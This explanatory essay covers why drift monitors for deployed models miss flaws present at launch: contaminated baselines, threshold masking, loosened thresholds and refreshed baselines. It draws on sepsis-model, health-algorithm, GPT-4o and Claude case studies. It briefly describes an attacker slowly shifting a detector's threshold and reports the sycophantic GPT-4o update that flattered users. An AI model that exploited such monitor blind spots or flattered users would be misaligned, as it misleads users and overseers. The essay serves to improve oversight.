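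Drift detectors are much better at catching flaws that rarely showed up at launch. Nigenda and colleagues describe a model for home loan applications whose training data left out certain groups. If people from those groups later apply, the model's decisions may become biased. The model had this weakness from the beginning, but hardly any cases in the reference period revealed it. A bias monitor could detect the rise in bias once enough people from those groups had applied.

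Whether the same assistant triggers an alert therefore depends on when the retailer recorded its reference period. Suppose the retailer launched in a season when refund questions made up only 1% of traffic. If the assistant still answered 40% of them wrongly, the overall error rate would have been 0.4%, and the upper limit would have been six wrong replies in the daily sample. When refund questions later rose to 10% of traffic, the sample would have contained about 20 wrong replies, and an alert on the first day would have been almost certain. A retailer that launched with refund questions already at 10% gets no such alert, even though its assistant is the same and also gives 4,000 wrong replies a day.

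Monitoring each topic separately helped to catch a drop in quality in Li's simulation, but here it would remove even this chance of discovery. A monitor that tracked only refund questions would have a reference error rate of 40%. The error rate it measured would stay at 40% however many customers asked about refunds, so it would raise no alert.

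## How past failures and retuning widen the threshold

A constant flaw sets the centre of a monitor's normal range, while an intermittent one widens the range, because a few bad days in the reference period increase the standard deviation used to set the limits. Statisticians call faulty cases in a reference period that is assumed to be sound contamination. A team can also widen the range later, by loosening a threshold after false alarms or by replacing the baseline after an unexplained alert.

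### Three bad days in thirty

Suppose the retailer has a second assistant, which answers questions about deliveries. It also sends 100,000 replies a day, and graders check 2,500 of them. Normally 1% of its replies are wrong, and random sampling gives the measured daily rate a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. A limit three standard deviations above the mean would be 1.6%.

The retailer uses 30 days as its reference period. On three of those days the link to the courier's tracking system failed, the assistant guessed at delivery dates, and the error rate rose to 5%. Nobody removed those days from the record. The mean of the 30 daily rates is then

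(27 × 1% + 3 × 5%) / 30 = 1.4%

Ordinary variation contributes 0.2² = 0.04 to the variance, and the gap between good and bad days contributes 0.9 × 0.1 × 4² = 1.44. The standard deviation is therefore √1.48, or about 1.22 points, which is six times as large as in clean data. The upper limit becomes 1.4% + 3.65% = 5.05%.

If the link fails again and the error rate returns to 5%, it will be just inside the 5.05% limit. Random variation would still push the measured rate over the limit on somewhat less than half of such days. If a smaller, unrelated fault raised the error rate to 4% and kept it there, the monitor would hardly ever raise an alert, even though the assistant would give 3,000 extra wrong replies a day. The lower limit is below zero, so it can never trigger an alert.

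| Bad days among the 30 | Mean | Standard deviation | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 0.20 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 1.13% | 0.75 | 3.4% |
| 2 | 1.27% | 1.02 | 4.3% |
| 3 | 1.40% | 1.22 | 5.05% |
| 4 | 1.53% | 1.37 | 5.7% |
| 6 | 1.80% | 1.61 | 6.6% |

A single bad day more than doubles the limit.

### The one-tenth rule

Three days in thirty is the tipping point for any incident, not just this one. Let b be the ordinary error rate, d the rise during an incident, and ε the share of the reference period that the incident fills. Ignoring ordinary noise,

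mean = b + εd

standard deviation = d√(ε(1 − ε))

A monitor with its limit at the mean plus k standard deviations flags a repeat of the incident only if

b + d > b + εd + kd√(ε(1 − ε))

Subtracting b + εd from both sides and dividing by d gives 1 − ε > k√(ε(1 − ε)). Squaring this and dividing by 1 − ε gives 1 − ε > k²ε, or

ε < 1/(1 + k²)

For k = 3, the monitor can't flag a repeat if the incident filled a tenth or more of the reference period. For k = 2 the share is a fifth, and for k = 4 it is a seventeenth. If the retailer widened its limits to four standard deviations to reduce false alarms, two bad days in 30 would be enough to hide a repeat.

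The size of the incident, d, cancels out. If the error rate had been 50% on the three bad days, the upper limit would have been about 50%. The monitor would still flag a repeat clearly worse than the original.

A standard inequality in probability theory extends the bound to data with any distribution. At most 1/(1 + k²) of a set of values can be k or more standard deviations above their mean. A monitor with a limit three standard deviations above the mean therefore can't flag more than a tenth of its reference period as too high, even if the system was failing for half of that period.

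By default, NannyML splits the data into ten chunks and sets its limits three standard deviations from the mean. In a set of ten values, none can be more than three standard deviations above the mean. With both defaults, the upper limit is therefore at least as high as the value for the worst chunk in the reference period, even if that chunk was far worse than the rest.

The general name for this problem is masking. *Should I Raise The Red Flag?* (2019), a survey of anomaly scoring, explains that one anomaly masks another if the second would stand out only without the first. It also describes a deliberate version. An attacker who knows that a detector keeps updating its threshold can feed it fake data that stays inside the accepted range but gradually shifts the threshold, until the real attack is inside the range too.

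If the reference period rolls forward each day, the threshold can widen without an attacker. Suppose the delivery assistant's monitor uses the previous 30 days, all of them clean, and then the courier link fails permanently. On the first day the limit is 1.6%, so an error rate of 5% triggers an alert. The alerts continue as the limit rises to 3.4% on the second day and 4.3% on the third. By the fifth day the limit is 5.7% and the alerts have nearly stopped, although the assistant is still giving 5,000 wrong replies a day. With a seven-day window, the shortest that WhyLabs documents, the alerts would mostly stop after the first day, because one day is more than a tenth of the window.

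### Contamination and percentile thresholds

Contamination can also raise a threshold set at a percentile of past scores, even though that threshold doesn't depend on a standard deviation. The conformal p-value depends on where a new item's score ranks among the reference scores, so at an alert level α only a fixed number of top ranks trigger an alert. High-scoring faulty reference items occupy some of those ranks.

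Bashari and colleagues prove a lemma about the effect on false alarms. If the reference set contains n₀ sound and n₁ faulty items, and the new item is sound, then

P(p ≤ α) ≤ α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) × (1 − α − E[F₁(Q)])

Here P(p ≤ α) is the false-alarm rate, and Q is the score a new item must exceed to trigger an alert. F₁(Q) is the share of faulty reference items that score at or below Q, and E is the average over the reference sets the team might have drawn. The false-alarm rate drops below α, and it drops further when the reference set contains more faulty items and when more of them score above Q.

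This requires E[F₁(Q)] < 1 − α, so that on average more than a share α of the faulty items score above Q. A reasonably accurate scoring model meets this condition for most faults. If faulty items tend to score lower than sound ones, the condition fails and false alarms can exceed α.

The monitor achieves a lower false-alarm rate by using a higher threshold, which new faults must also exceed to trigger an alert. Suppose the retailer has 1,000 reference replies, of which 50 are faulty and have the highest scores. At α = 2%, a new reply triggers an alert only if its score is among the top 20 of 1,001. A new fault of the same kind will outscore all 950 sound replies, but it is equally likely to take any of the 51 places among the faulty ones, so its chance of ranking in the top 20 is 20/51, or about 39%. If the retailer had removed the 50 faulty replies, the monitor would have flagged every such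 fault.

This example is consistent with the lemma. Of the 50 faulty replies, 31 score at or below Q, so F₁(Q) is 0.62 and the false-alarm rate can be at most about 0.1%. The actual rate is zero because no sound reply scores higher than the faulty ones.

Faulty reference replies weaken this monitor more gradually than they weaken a limit based on standard deviations. With 19 faulty replies in the 1,000, the monitor would still flag every new fault of that kind. With more, the share it flags is roughly α divided by the contamination rate. The same limit would apply to the original refund assistant, even with a perfect scoring model. If 4% of the reference replies were wrong and all of them scored highest, a monitor with α = 1% would flag only about a quarter of the new wrong replies.

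Bashari and colleagues measured the loss on six image datasets. The normal items were photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of ten kinds of object. The outliers came from other collections, such as handwritten digits, house numbers and textures. Each reference set had 3,000 images, of which 1%, 3% or 5% were outliers, and each test set had 950 normal images and 50 outliers. They averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data and compared each contaminated reference set with one from which they had removed every outlier. The table shows detections with the contaminated set as a share of detections with the clean one, calculated from their averages.

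| Contamination | α = 1% | α = 2% | α = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86% | 91% | 94% |
| 3% | 65% | 75% | 81% |
| 5% | 51% | 60% | 69% |

With α set to 1% and contamination at 5%, the detector missed about half of the outliers it would have caught without contamination. Its false-alarm rate was 0.4%, well below the 1% target. The loss was smaller at higher values of α because the outliers then made up a smaller share of the scores above the alert threshold.

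These are relative figures, and the detector was weak to begin with. At α = 1%, it caught about 22% of texture outliers with a clean reference set and 12% with 5% contamination. The scoring model had also learned from data with the same contamination, but that doesn't explain the gap, since both reference sets used the same model. Perfect scoring would have made the relative loss larger, because all 150 outliers would have ranked at the top of a 3,000-image reference set, leaving only about 20% of the detections. Bashari and colleagues found the same pattern in three tabular datasets, including one on credit card fraud.

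### Deleting high scores and labelling them

Trying to remove faults by deleting the highest-scoring reference items raises the false-alarm rate, because some sound items also have high scores. Suppose all 1,000 reference replies are sound and the retailer deletes the top 50 anyway. New traffic will still contain sound replies with scores as high as those. At α = 2%, a new sound reply now triggers an alert if it ranks in the top 69 when added to the original 1,000, so the false-alarm rate is 69 out of 1,001, or 6.9%.

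In the image experiments, Bashari and colleagues deleted exactly as many items as there were outliers, a number a real team wouldn't know. The false-alarm rate still exceeded the 1% target, reaching 1.7% at 1% contamination and 3.6% at 5% contamination.

Their own method, Label-Trim, has people check the highest-scoring items before anything is deleted:

1. Sort the reference items by anomaly score.
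2. Have people label the m highest-scoring items as sound or faulty.
3. Delete the faulty ones and keep the sound ones.
4. Compute p-values from the remaining items as before.

They prove that the false-alarm rate is at most about α + 1/(n₀ + 1). This holds if m is no more than α(n + 1), where n is the size of the reference set, and if any faulty items left in the set still tend to score highly. In the example with 50 faulty replies among 1,000, the proof allows 20 labels. Deleting those 20 replies would raise the share of new faults that the monitor flags from 39% to 76%. With 50 labels, the monitor would flag every new fault, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

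At α = 1%, the proof covers 30 labels for a reference set of 3,000 images, but Bashari and colleagues used 50 and the false-alarm rate still stayed at or below about 1%. With 1% contamination, the method made practically as many detections as with a clean reference set. It made 98% as many at 3% contamination and 91% as many at 5%. The drop at 5% is partly because 50 labels can remove at most 50 of the 150 outliers in the set.

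Another experiment used the same 50 labels on a random selection of items and kept only the sound ones as the reference set. At α = 1% this detected nothing. Even with 50 reference items, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2%, so no item could trigger an alert.

Label-Trim depends on the scoring model to rank the faulty items near the top. If the score measures how unusual a reply is, a faulty reply such as "Yes, you can return sale items" may score low when the assistant has been giving it since launch. The people labelling the top 50 replies would then never see it.

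### Thresholds loosened after false alarms

Even when the reference period is clean, the threshold can end up too wide because people adjust it. They usually have good reason to, since a monitor that constantly raises false alarms is of little use.

*KAISEN* (2026), a study of fairness audits for clinical risk models, measures the effects of raising an alert threshold. It used a CUSUM monitor, which adds up deviations over successive windows and raises an alert when the total passes the threshold. The monitor tracked a fairness gap between patients who had Medicaid or no insurance and patients with commercial insurance, in windows of 1,200 patients. Each of 48 runs contained an artificial shift. When the threshold rose from four standard deviations to eight, the average time to a false alarm grew from 10 windows to 52. Detections fell only from 41 to 38, but the average delay nearly doubled,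 from 1.46 windows to 2.87. A degraded model would therefore have scored about 3,400 patients before an alert, instead of 1,800. Both figures understate the delay because the averages leave out the shifts that the monitor missed.

Many teams would accept that exchange. But the experimenters had inserted the shifts themselves, so they knew which alarms were false. In live use, an engineer may call an alert false because an hour's search found no cause. If the retailer raised the delivery assistant's limit by a fifth after every unexplained alert, seven alerts would take it from 1.6% to 5.7%, above the error rate during the courier failure. If some of those alerts came from real but brief failures of the courier link, the retailer would have tuned its monitor to ignore them.

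*An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) reports a similar problem in practice. Reviewers of public health data received thousands of statistical alerts a day, gave up on them and went back to inspecting the data by hand. The paper argues that alerts tuned to match users' expectations often catch only the kinds of anomaly that reviewers already know about. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether few interesting alerts meant a calm day or badly set thresholds.

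### Alert fatigue in machine-learning teams

When engineers ignore alerts out of fatigue, the effect is like loosening the threshold, except that nobody records the change. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar and Garcia, 2024) reports interviews with 18 machine-learning engineers, many of whom worked in organisations that placed alerts on every input feature and every prediction. Too many false alarms led to fatigue and silenced alerts, which could hide real drops in performance. One engineer estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action and said, "You typically ignore most alerts." Another said teams struggled to set up alerts because "no one knows how to set those predicate values", the conditions that trigger an alert.

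Staff turnover made this worse. When the engineer who had chosen the bounds for each feature left, a successor had trouble interpreting them. A successor who can't tell why a limit is 1.6% has little reason to keep it when it triggers an unexplained alert.

To reduce the noise, one company was building a model that would check how often engineers had acted on earlier alerts of the same type before showing a new one. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an earlier version of the interview study, quotes an engineer's example of an alert that had appeared about 1,000 times and been ignored 45% of the time. Such a filter is itself calibrated on the engineers' past behaviour. If a real fault triggers an alert every day and the on-call engineer has no authority to fix it, the filter could learn to hide that alert.

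Experienced engineers in the interviews preferred to look through the alerts themselves rather than silence or reduce them. Once they knew the system's usual patterns, they could learn something about it even from false alarms. New colleagues didn't know those patterns. One team had newcomers shadow a colleague before going on call because they tended to panic during their first two rotations.

A larger survey gives weak support to the same conclusion. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries. Respondents complained of alert fatigue from false alarms and of having to tune thresholds by hand, but only 34% of participants, about 31 people, answered the open question about challenges. Both studies rely on practitioners' own accounts, so they show that alert fatigue is a familiar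 problem but not how often it has hidden a real fault.

### Baselines replaced after an alert

Replacing the baseline has a larger effect than loosening a threshold, because it moves the centre of the normal range as well as its width. Amazon's SageMaker lets a team replace the baseline when it retrains a model. Its pipelines include two checking steps: ClarifyCheck checks bias and explainability, and QualityCheck checks the quality of the data and the model. Each step always computes a new baseline. According to AWS's *Baseline calculation, drift detection and lifecycle with ClarifyCheck and QualityCheck steps*, two settings determine whether the step also compares the results with the old baseline and which baseline later checks use.

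| skip_check | register_new_baseline | Comparison with the old baseline | Baseline for later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | Yes | Old |
| False | True | Yes | New |
| True | False | No | Old |
| True | True | No | New |

With both settings on "True", the new results become the baseline without being compared with the old one. AWS says teams can use this combination on a pipeline's first run, when no earlier baseline exists. They can also use it when retraining after Model Monitor has detected a violation, if they want to skip the check and refresh the baseline.

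This is reasonable if the world has changed and the retrained model handles the change well, because the old baseline would keep producing violations that no longer matter. But if the violation came from a broken data feed that nobody has repaired, the team may retrain the model on the broken data and then record the result as normal. The documentation also offers the more cautious option of skipping the check but keeping the old baseline, so that later checks still use it. Later pipeline runs can use a new model version's baseline only after someone approves that version, which gives the team a chance to notice the problem.

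Like a rolling reference period, a baseline refreshed with each version can miss a slow decline, even if the team never skips a check. Suppose the retailer refreshes the baseline at every retraining and allows the error rate to be up to half a percentage point above the previous version's. After eight retrainings, the delivery assistant's error rate could have risen from 1% to 5% without ever exceeding the limit.

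Refreshing the refund assistant's baseline would make the seventh month's bad edit, which raised errors from 4% to 9%, look normal. Suppose the engineer who answers the alert finds no cause, assumes customers' questions have changed, and records a new baseline from that month's traffic after the edit. The limits would move from 1.4–6.6% to 5.2–12.8%, so an alert for high errors would require 65 wrong replies in the daily sample of 500, instead of 34. Reversing the edit would then trigger an alert on about nine days in ten, because the error rate would usually fall below the new lower limit.

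## Deployed systems whose flaws stayed constant

The refund assistant is invented, but researchers and companies have documented real systems with flaws that comparison with past behaviour would probably have missed. The best-studied is a model that warns hospitals about sepsis. Another is a health-risk algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for need. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered users and restored an earlier one, which may have had a milder form of the same flaw. Three bugs in Anthropic's Claude are a counterexample, because Claude's earlier behaviour was the right baseline.

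Of these investigations, only a 2024 trial of the sepsis model's second version reports a test for drift. For the others, we infer from the published figures what a monitor calibrated on launch behaviour would have shown.

### A sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model that gives each hospital patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and updates it about every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. At Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, a score of 6 or more triggered an alert. Epic had suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

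In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%), but only about one in eight of those stays involved sepsis. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received timely antibiotics, so it added little to what doctors were already doing.

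Such models are often judged by their AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring gives 0.5. Epic's model scored 0.63, well below the figure Epic had reported.

Part of that gap comes from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the researchers accepted Epic's analysis as correct on its own terms. But he objected that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning.

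Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues found in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024) that an evaluation's result also depends heavily on which scores it counts. They used 77,582 Michigan hospital stays from October 2018 to December 2020.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
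| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign that doctors had begun treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. The model uses some of those orders as inputs, so a high score may partly reflect a doctor's existing suspicion. The model also has less data early in a stay, which could explain some of the drop. Kamran and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing patients with similar numbers of orders.

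Epic disputes the wider conclusion. According to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review, a spokesperson pointed to other organisations that had studied the same model under different workflows and reported better patient outcomes. Both claims could be true, because an alert can help a busy ward even if it often repeats what a doctor already suspects. But a hospital that expected early warnings would have received few of them from the start.

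### The same model before and during the pandemic

The share of patients who trigger an alert is an obvious signal for a hospital to monitor, since the software already logs it. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) published the weekly figures for four health systems, including Michigan's, in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. In the eight weeks before each hospital's first case of COVID-19, the share stayed between 8.5% and 9.6%.

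If the hospitals had used those eight weeks as a reference period and set control limits three standard deviations from the mean, the limits would have been about 7.7% and 10.3%. The range is narrow because the alert rate was steady. Michigan's model was probably missing most of its sepsis cases at the time, since these weeks fall within the period that Kamran and colleagues studied, but the alert rate did not reveal this.

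The same monitor would have responded to the pandemic. The share of patients with an alert rose to 10.6% in the week starting seven days after the first case, then to 15%, 21% and 23%. Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. Judging by the pooled figures, the monitor would have flagged the rise at least a week before the pause.

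*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the extra alerts to the virus, which changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong, Cao and colleagues are more cautious. Hospitals had cancelled elective operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which could explain why a higher share of them triggered alerts. The total number of alerts also rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Their study didn't measure whether the alerts were right.

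If the alert rate had later fallen back to 9%, the monitor would have stopped signalling drift, and the hospitals would have had the same model as before. Michigan apparently did go back to that model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) states that all four health systems in the study, including Michigan, used the original model for live alerts until they replaced it with version 2. Michigan's data on the new version begin in November 2024. More than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025, about seven years after its release.

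The size of the flaw varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites validations of the original model with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Some of that spread arises because the studies counted scores and defined sepsis differently, but Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* also describes differences among nine hospitals within a single study. A hospital therefore can't infer its error rate from Michigan's, just as it can't infer it from its own alert history.

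### A drift check that found no drift

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022 and allowed each health system to train it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits and found an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same visits. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The comparison excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model is unreliable then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

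For *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran version 2 at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham from March to August 2024, scoring 198,494 visits without showing the scores to doctors. They calculated the AUROC and precision (the share of flagged patients who had sepsis) each week and detected no drift.

At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alerts, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, but only 11.4% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess almost nine patients to find one case. Under the definition of sepsis used in US hospital quality reporting, precision was 6.8%.

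A precision of 11% is less clearly a flaw than the original model's missed cases. Sepsis occurred in only 2.9% of visits, so even a good model would flag many healthy patients. A hospital with enough nurses might accept nine assessments per sepsis case, but another might not. The drift check can't show whether the precision is acceptable, because it gives the same result whether precision holds steady for six months at 11% or at 60%. Dutta and colleagues published both the precision and the drift result, but a dashboard that showed only the drift check would have omitted the precision, which matters more to the nurses.

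### An algorithm that predicted the wrong thing accurately

US health systems use commercial algorithms to decide which patients with complex conditions should get extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one that affected millions of people. At any given risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients and had more signs of uncontrolled illness. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

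The algorithm predicted how much a patient would cost, and the health systems used the prediction to measure how much care the patient needed. Because Black patients had less access to care, the health care system spent less on them than on white patients who were equally ill. According to SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, a set of slides on the study, the algorithm worked as designed and predicted cost accurately for both groups.

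This makes the flaw harder to detect than the refund assistant's. The retailer's graders know the refund policy, so they can find the 4% error rate that the drift detector misses. A health system that checked this algorithm's predictions against actual costs would have found them accurate at launch and ever since. The algorithm would also have met an acceptance limit on the size of the cost error. A monitor that tracked the racial mix of patients receiving help would have recorded 17.7% as its baseline and raised an alert only if that share had changed.

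Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the algorithm's scores with how ill the patients were, which the algorithm didn't predict. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, they took the result to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias on a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients and worked with them to replace cost as the prediction target. In the article's account, cost had seemed a sensible target because sicker people tend to cost more and other algorithms used for this purpose also predicted it.

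The bias came from the choice of target, so it must have been present from the first day of use and would have lasted until someone changed the target. In Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms*, Obermeyer lists the manufacturer, the hospitals, the doctors and the patients among those who hadn't noticed it. He told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that he hoped developers would run basic audits before a product reaches a patient.

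### The GPT-4o update and the version that OpenAI restored

Sycophancy in a chatbot is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

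OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, its staff had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. They responded quickly to this acute regression, changing the model's system prompt that night and starting to restore the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's tests before launch had missed the model's sycophancy, and none of its deployment evaluations measured it. Most automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results.

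A drift detector might not have done better unless it tracked sycophancy directly. People often like agreeable answers, so the update could well have increased the share of replies that users rated with a thumbs-up. A monitor that raised alerts only when that share fell would then have missed the fault. OpenAI suspects that training on those ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

A detector that used the previous version as its reference could have caught the change if it measured the right signal, but it would not have flagged the version restored by the rollback. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a test contains 1,000 questions in which the user states a false belief. The earlier version agrees with the user on 300 and the April update on 600. The detector raises an alert after the update and stops when the earlier version returns, although that version still agrees with 30%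 of the false beliefs. If OpenAI could tolerate only 5%, both versions would fail.

OpenAI describes the restored version as having "more balanced responses" than the withdrawn update. Its account includes no measurement of sycophancy for either version, so it doesn't establish how sycophantic the restored version was. It does suggest that the tendency was older than the update, because staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the main training signal had been "holding sycophancy in check".

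After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. It could use these evaluations to assess the restored version as well as later ones, if the pass mark isn't simply the restored version's own score.

### Three faults in Claude

Comparing a system with its past behaviour is the right approach when the system worked acceptably and then got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes such a case, in which three overlapping bugs degraded its Claude models' answers.

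| Fault | Began | Known extent | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to servers set up for very long texts | 5 August | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, rising to 16% in the worst hour | From 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September |
| Corrupted output, such as Thai characters in an English reply | 25 August | Some requests to three models | 2 September |
| A compiler bug that could discard the most likely next word | 25 or 26 August | Claude Haiku 3.5, possibly two other models | 4 September, and 12 September for Claude Opus 3 |

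Users began to complain in early August. At first Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback, and it began investigating only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

It gives several reasons for the delay. The evaluations didn't capture the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Each bug also caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. A routine change in how the servers shared their load had sent many more requests to the wrong place, but when complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that change.

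A drift detector like the refund assistant's monitor would have had difficulty detecting the fault in the first weeks. If 0.8% of replies came from a faulty server and all of them were wrong, the error rate would rise from 4% to about 4.8%. With 500 graded replies a day, the chance of an alert would be about 3% each day, and slightly under one half over the whole period from 5 to 29 August. If 16% of replies came from the faulty server, the error rate would be about 19%, and the monitor would raise an alert the same day. But many misrouted requests probably still got usable answers, which would have made the fault harder to detect at either level.

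Users could notice the fault more easily than someone looking at average results, because once the system had sent a person's request to the wrong server, it tended to send their follow-up requests there too. A fault that was small overall could therefore be serious for a particular person. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the affected period had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems and that it has developed tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones.

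Users were again the first to notice when Claude Code got worse in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces their complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster, and reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It fixed the bug on 10 April.
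- On 16 April it told the model to write shorter replies, and withdrew the instruction four days later.

Internal evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. The instruction about length had passed several weeks of testing, and one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. Sampling error alone can hide a drop of that size. If a model scores about 80% on runs of 500 fresh questions each, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points.

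The lower reasoning setting was a different kind of problem, because Anthropic had already measured a slight loss of intelligence and decided the extra speed was worth it. A drift detector could have confirmed the loss, but Anthropic could learn only from customers that they didn't accept it.

### How people discovered the faults

| Fault | Who noticed it | What they compared the system with |
|---|---|---|
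| Sepsis cases that Epic's original model missed | University researchers | Patients' records, under a stated definition of sepsis |
| Surge of sepsis alerts in 2020 | Nurses | The number of alerts they could handle |
| Racial bias in the health-risk algorithm | University researchers | How ill the patients were |
| Sycophancy in the April 2025 update | Users and OpenAI staff | The earlier version and the behaviour OpenAI wanted |
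| Bugs in Claude | Users | The answers they were used to |

People who used the systems every day noticed the sudden faults within days or weeks. The two constant faults went undetected for much longer, probably because nurses and patients had never known a better version to compare with. In both cases, researchers obtained the system's individual scores and matched them with outcomes they had defined themselves. Michigan's hospital had everything needed for this in its own records, but the validation was published about three years after Epic released the model.

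These cases can't show how common launch flaws are, because they were chosen as examples of such flaws. They are also known only because somebody investigated. Academic hospitals keep detailed records of each patient's outcome and employ people who publish research. A retailer whose chatbot misstates a refund policy has neither, so its flaw is much less likely to appear in any collection of cases. If a drift detector exposed an old flaw, perhaps because more customers began asking the affected questions, the company might well fix it without publishing anything.

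Much of the evidence on Epic's model also comes from overlapping groups of researchers. Karandeep Singh co-wrote both Michigan studies of the model's accuracy, the study that counted alerts in 24 hospitals, the letter by Finlayson and colleagues, and the validation of version 2. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the accounts of their own mistakes and chose what to disclose.

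## Checking the reference period and adding limits that do not depend on it

A team can find a launch flaw by having people grade a sample of the reference period and comparing the result with an acceptance limit. The procedure has six steps:

1. Grade a random sample of the reference period before fixing it as the baseline.
2. Correct the result for the grader's own mistakes.
3. Grade important topics and groups of users separately.
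4. Set an acceptance limit.
5. Run that limit alongside the control limits.
6. Record every flaw that the owner accepts, with a name and a review date.

### Grading a random sample

Suppose the retailer had launched the refund assistant with a monitor that tracked only topics and reply lengths. The retailer plans to use the first four weeks as its reference period, but nobody has graded any of the 2.8 million replies from those weeks. It draws 300 of them at random, and someone who knows the refund policy grades each one. At a minute per reply, this takes five hours.

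The grader finds 12 wrong replies, or 4%. A different 300 would give a somewhat different figure, so the retailer needs a range. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the share of wrong replies in the sample, n is the sample size, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 12 errors in 300 replies, the interval runs from about 2.3% to 6.9%. All of it is well above the 0.5% that the owner would tolerate, so five hours of work is enough to show that these four weeks should not define what is acceptable.

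The sample has to be random and cover the whole period. Replies from the first morning might come mostly from staff trying out the assistant, and replies that customers complained about would overstate the error rate. The length of the period hardly affects the sample size needed, because 300 replies are about as informative for a period with 2.8 million replies as for one with 28,000.

It takes more work to show that an assistant meets the limit. An assistant with an error rate of exactly 0.5% has a 22% chance of producing 300 replies without an error, so a clean sample of that size proves little. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5%, the retailer needs a sample so large that an assistant at 0.5% would have at most a 5% chance of getting through it without an error:

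(1 − 0.005)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.995) = 597.6

That means 598 replies with no error. The number grows quickly as the limit gets stricter.

| Acceptance limit | Replies needed, all of them right | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1 hour |
| 1% | 299 | 5 hours |
| 0.5% | 598 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 50 hours |

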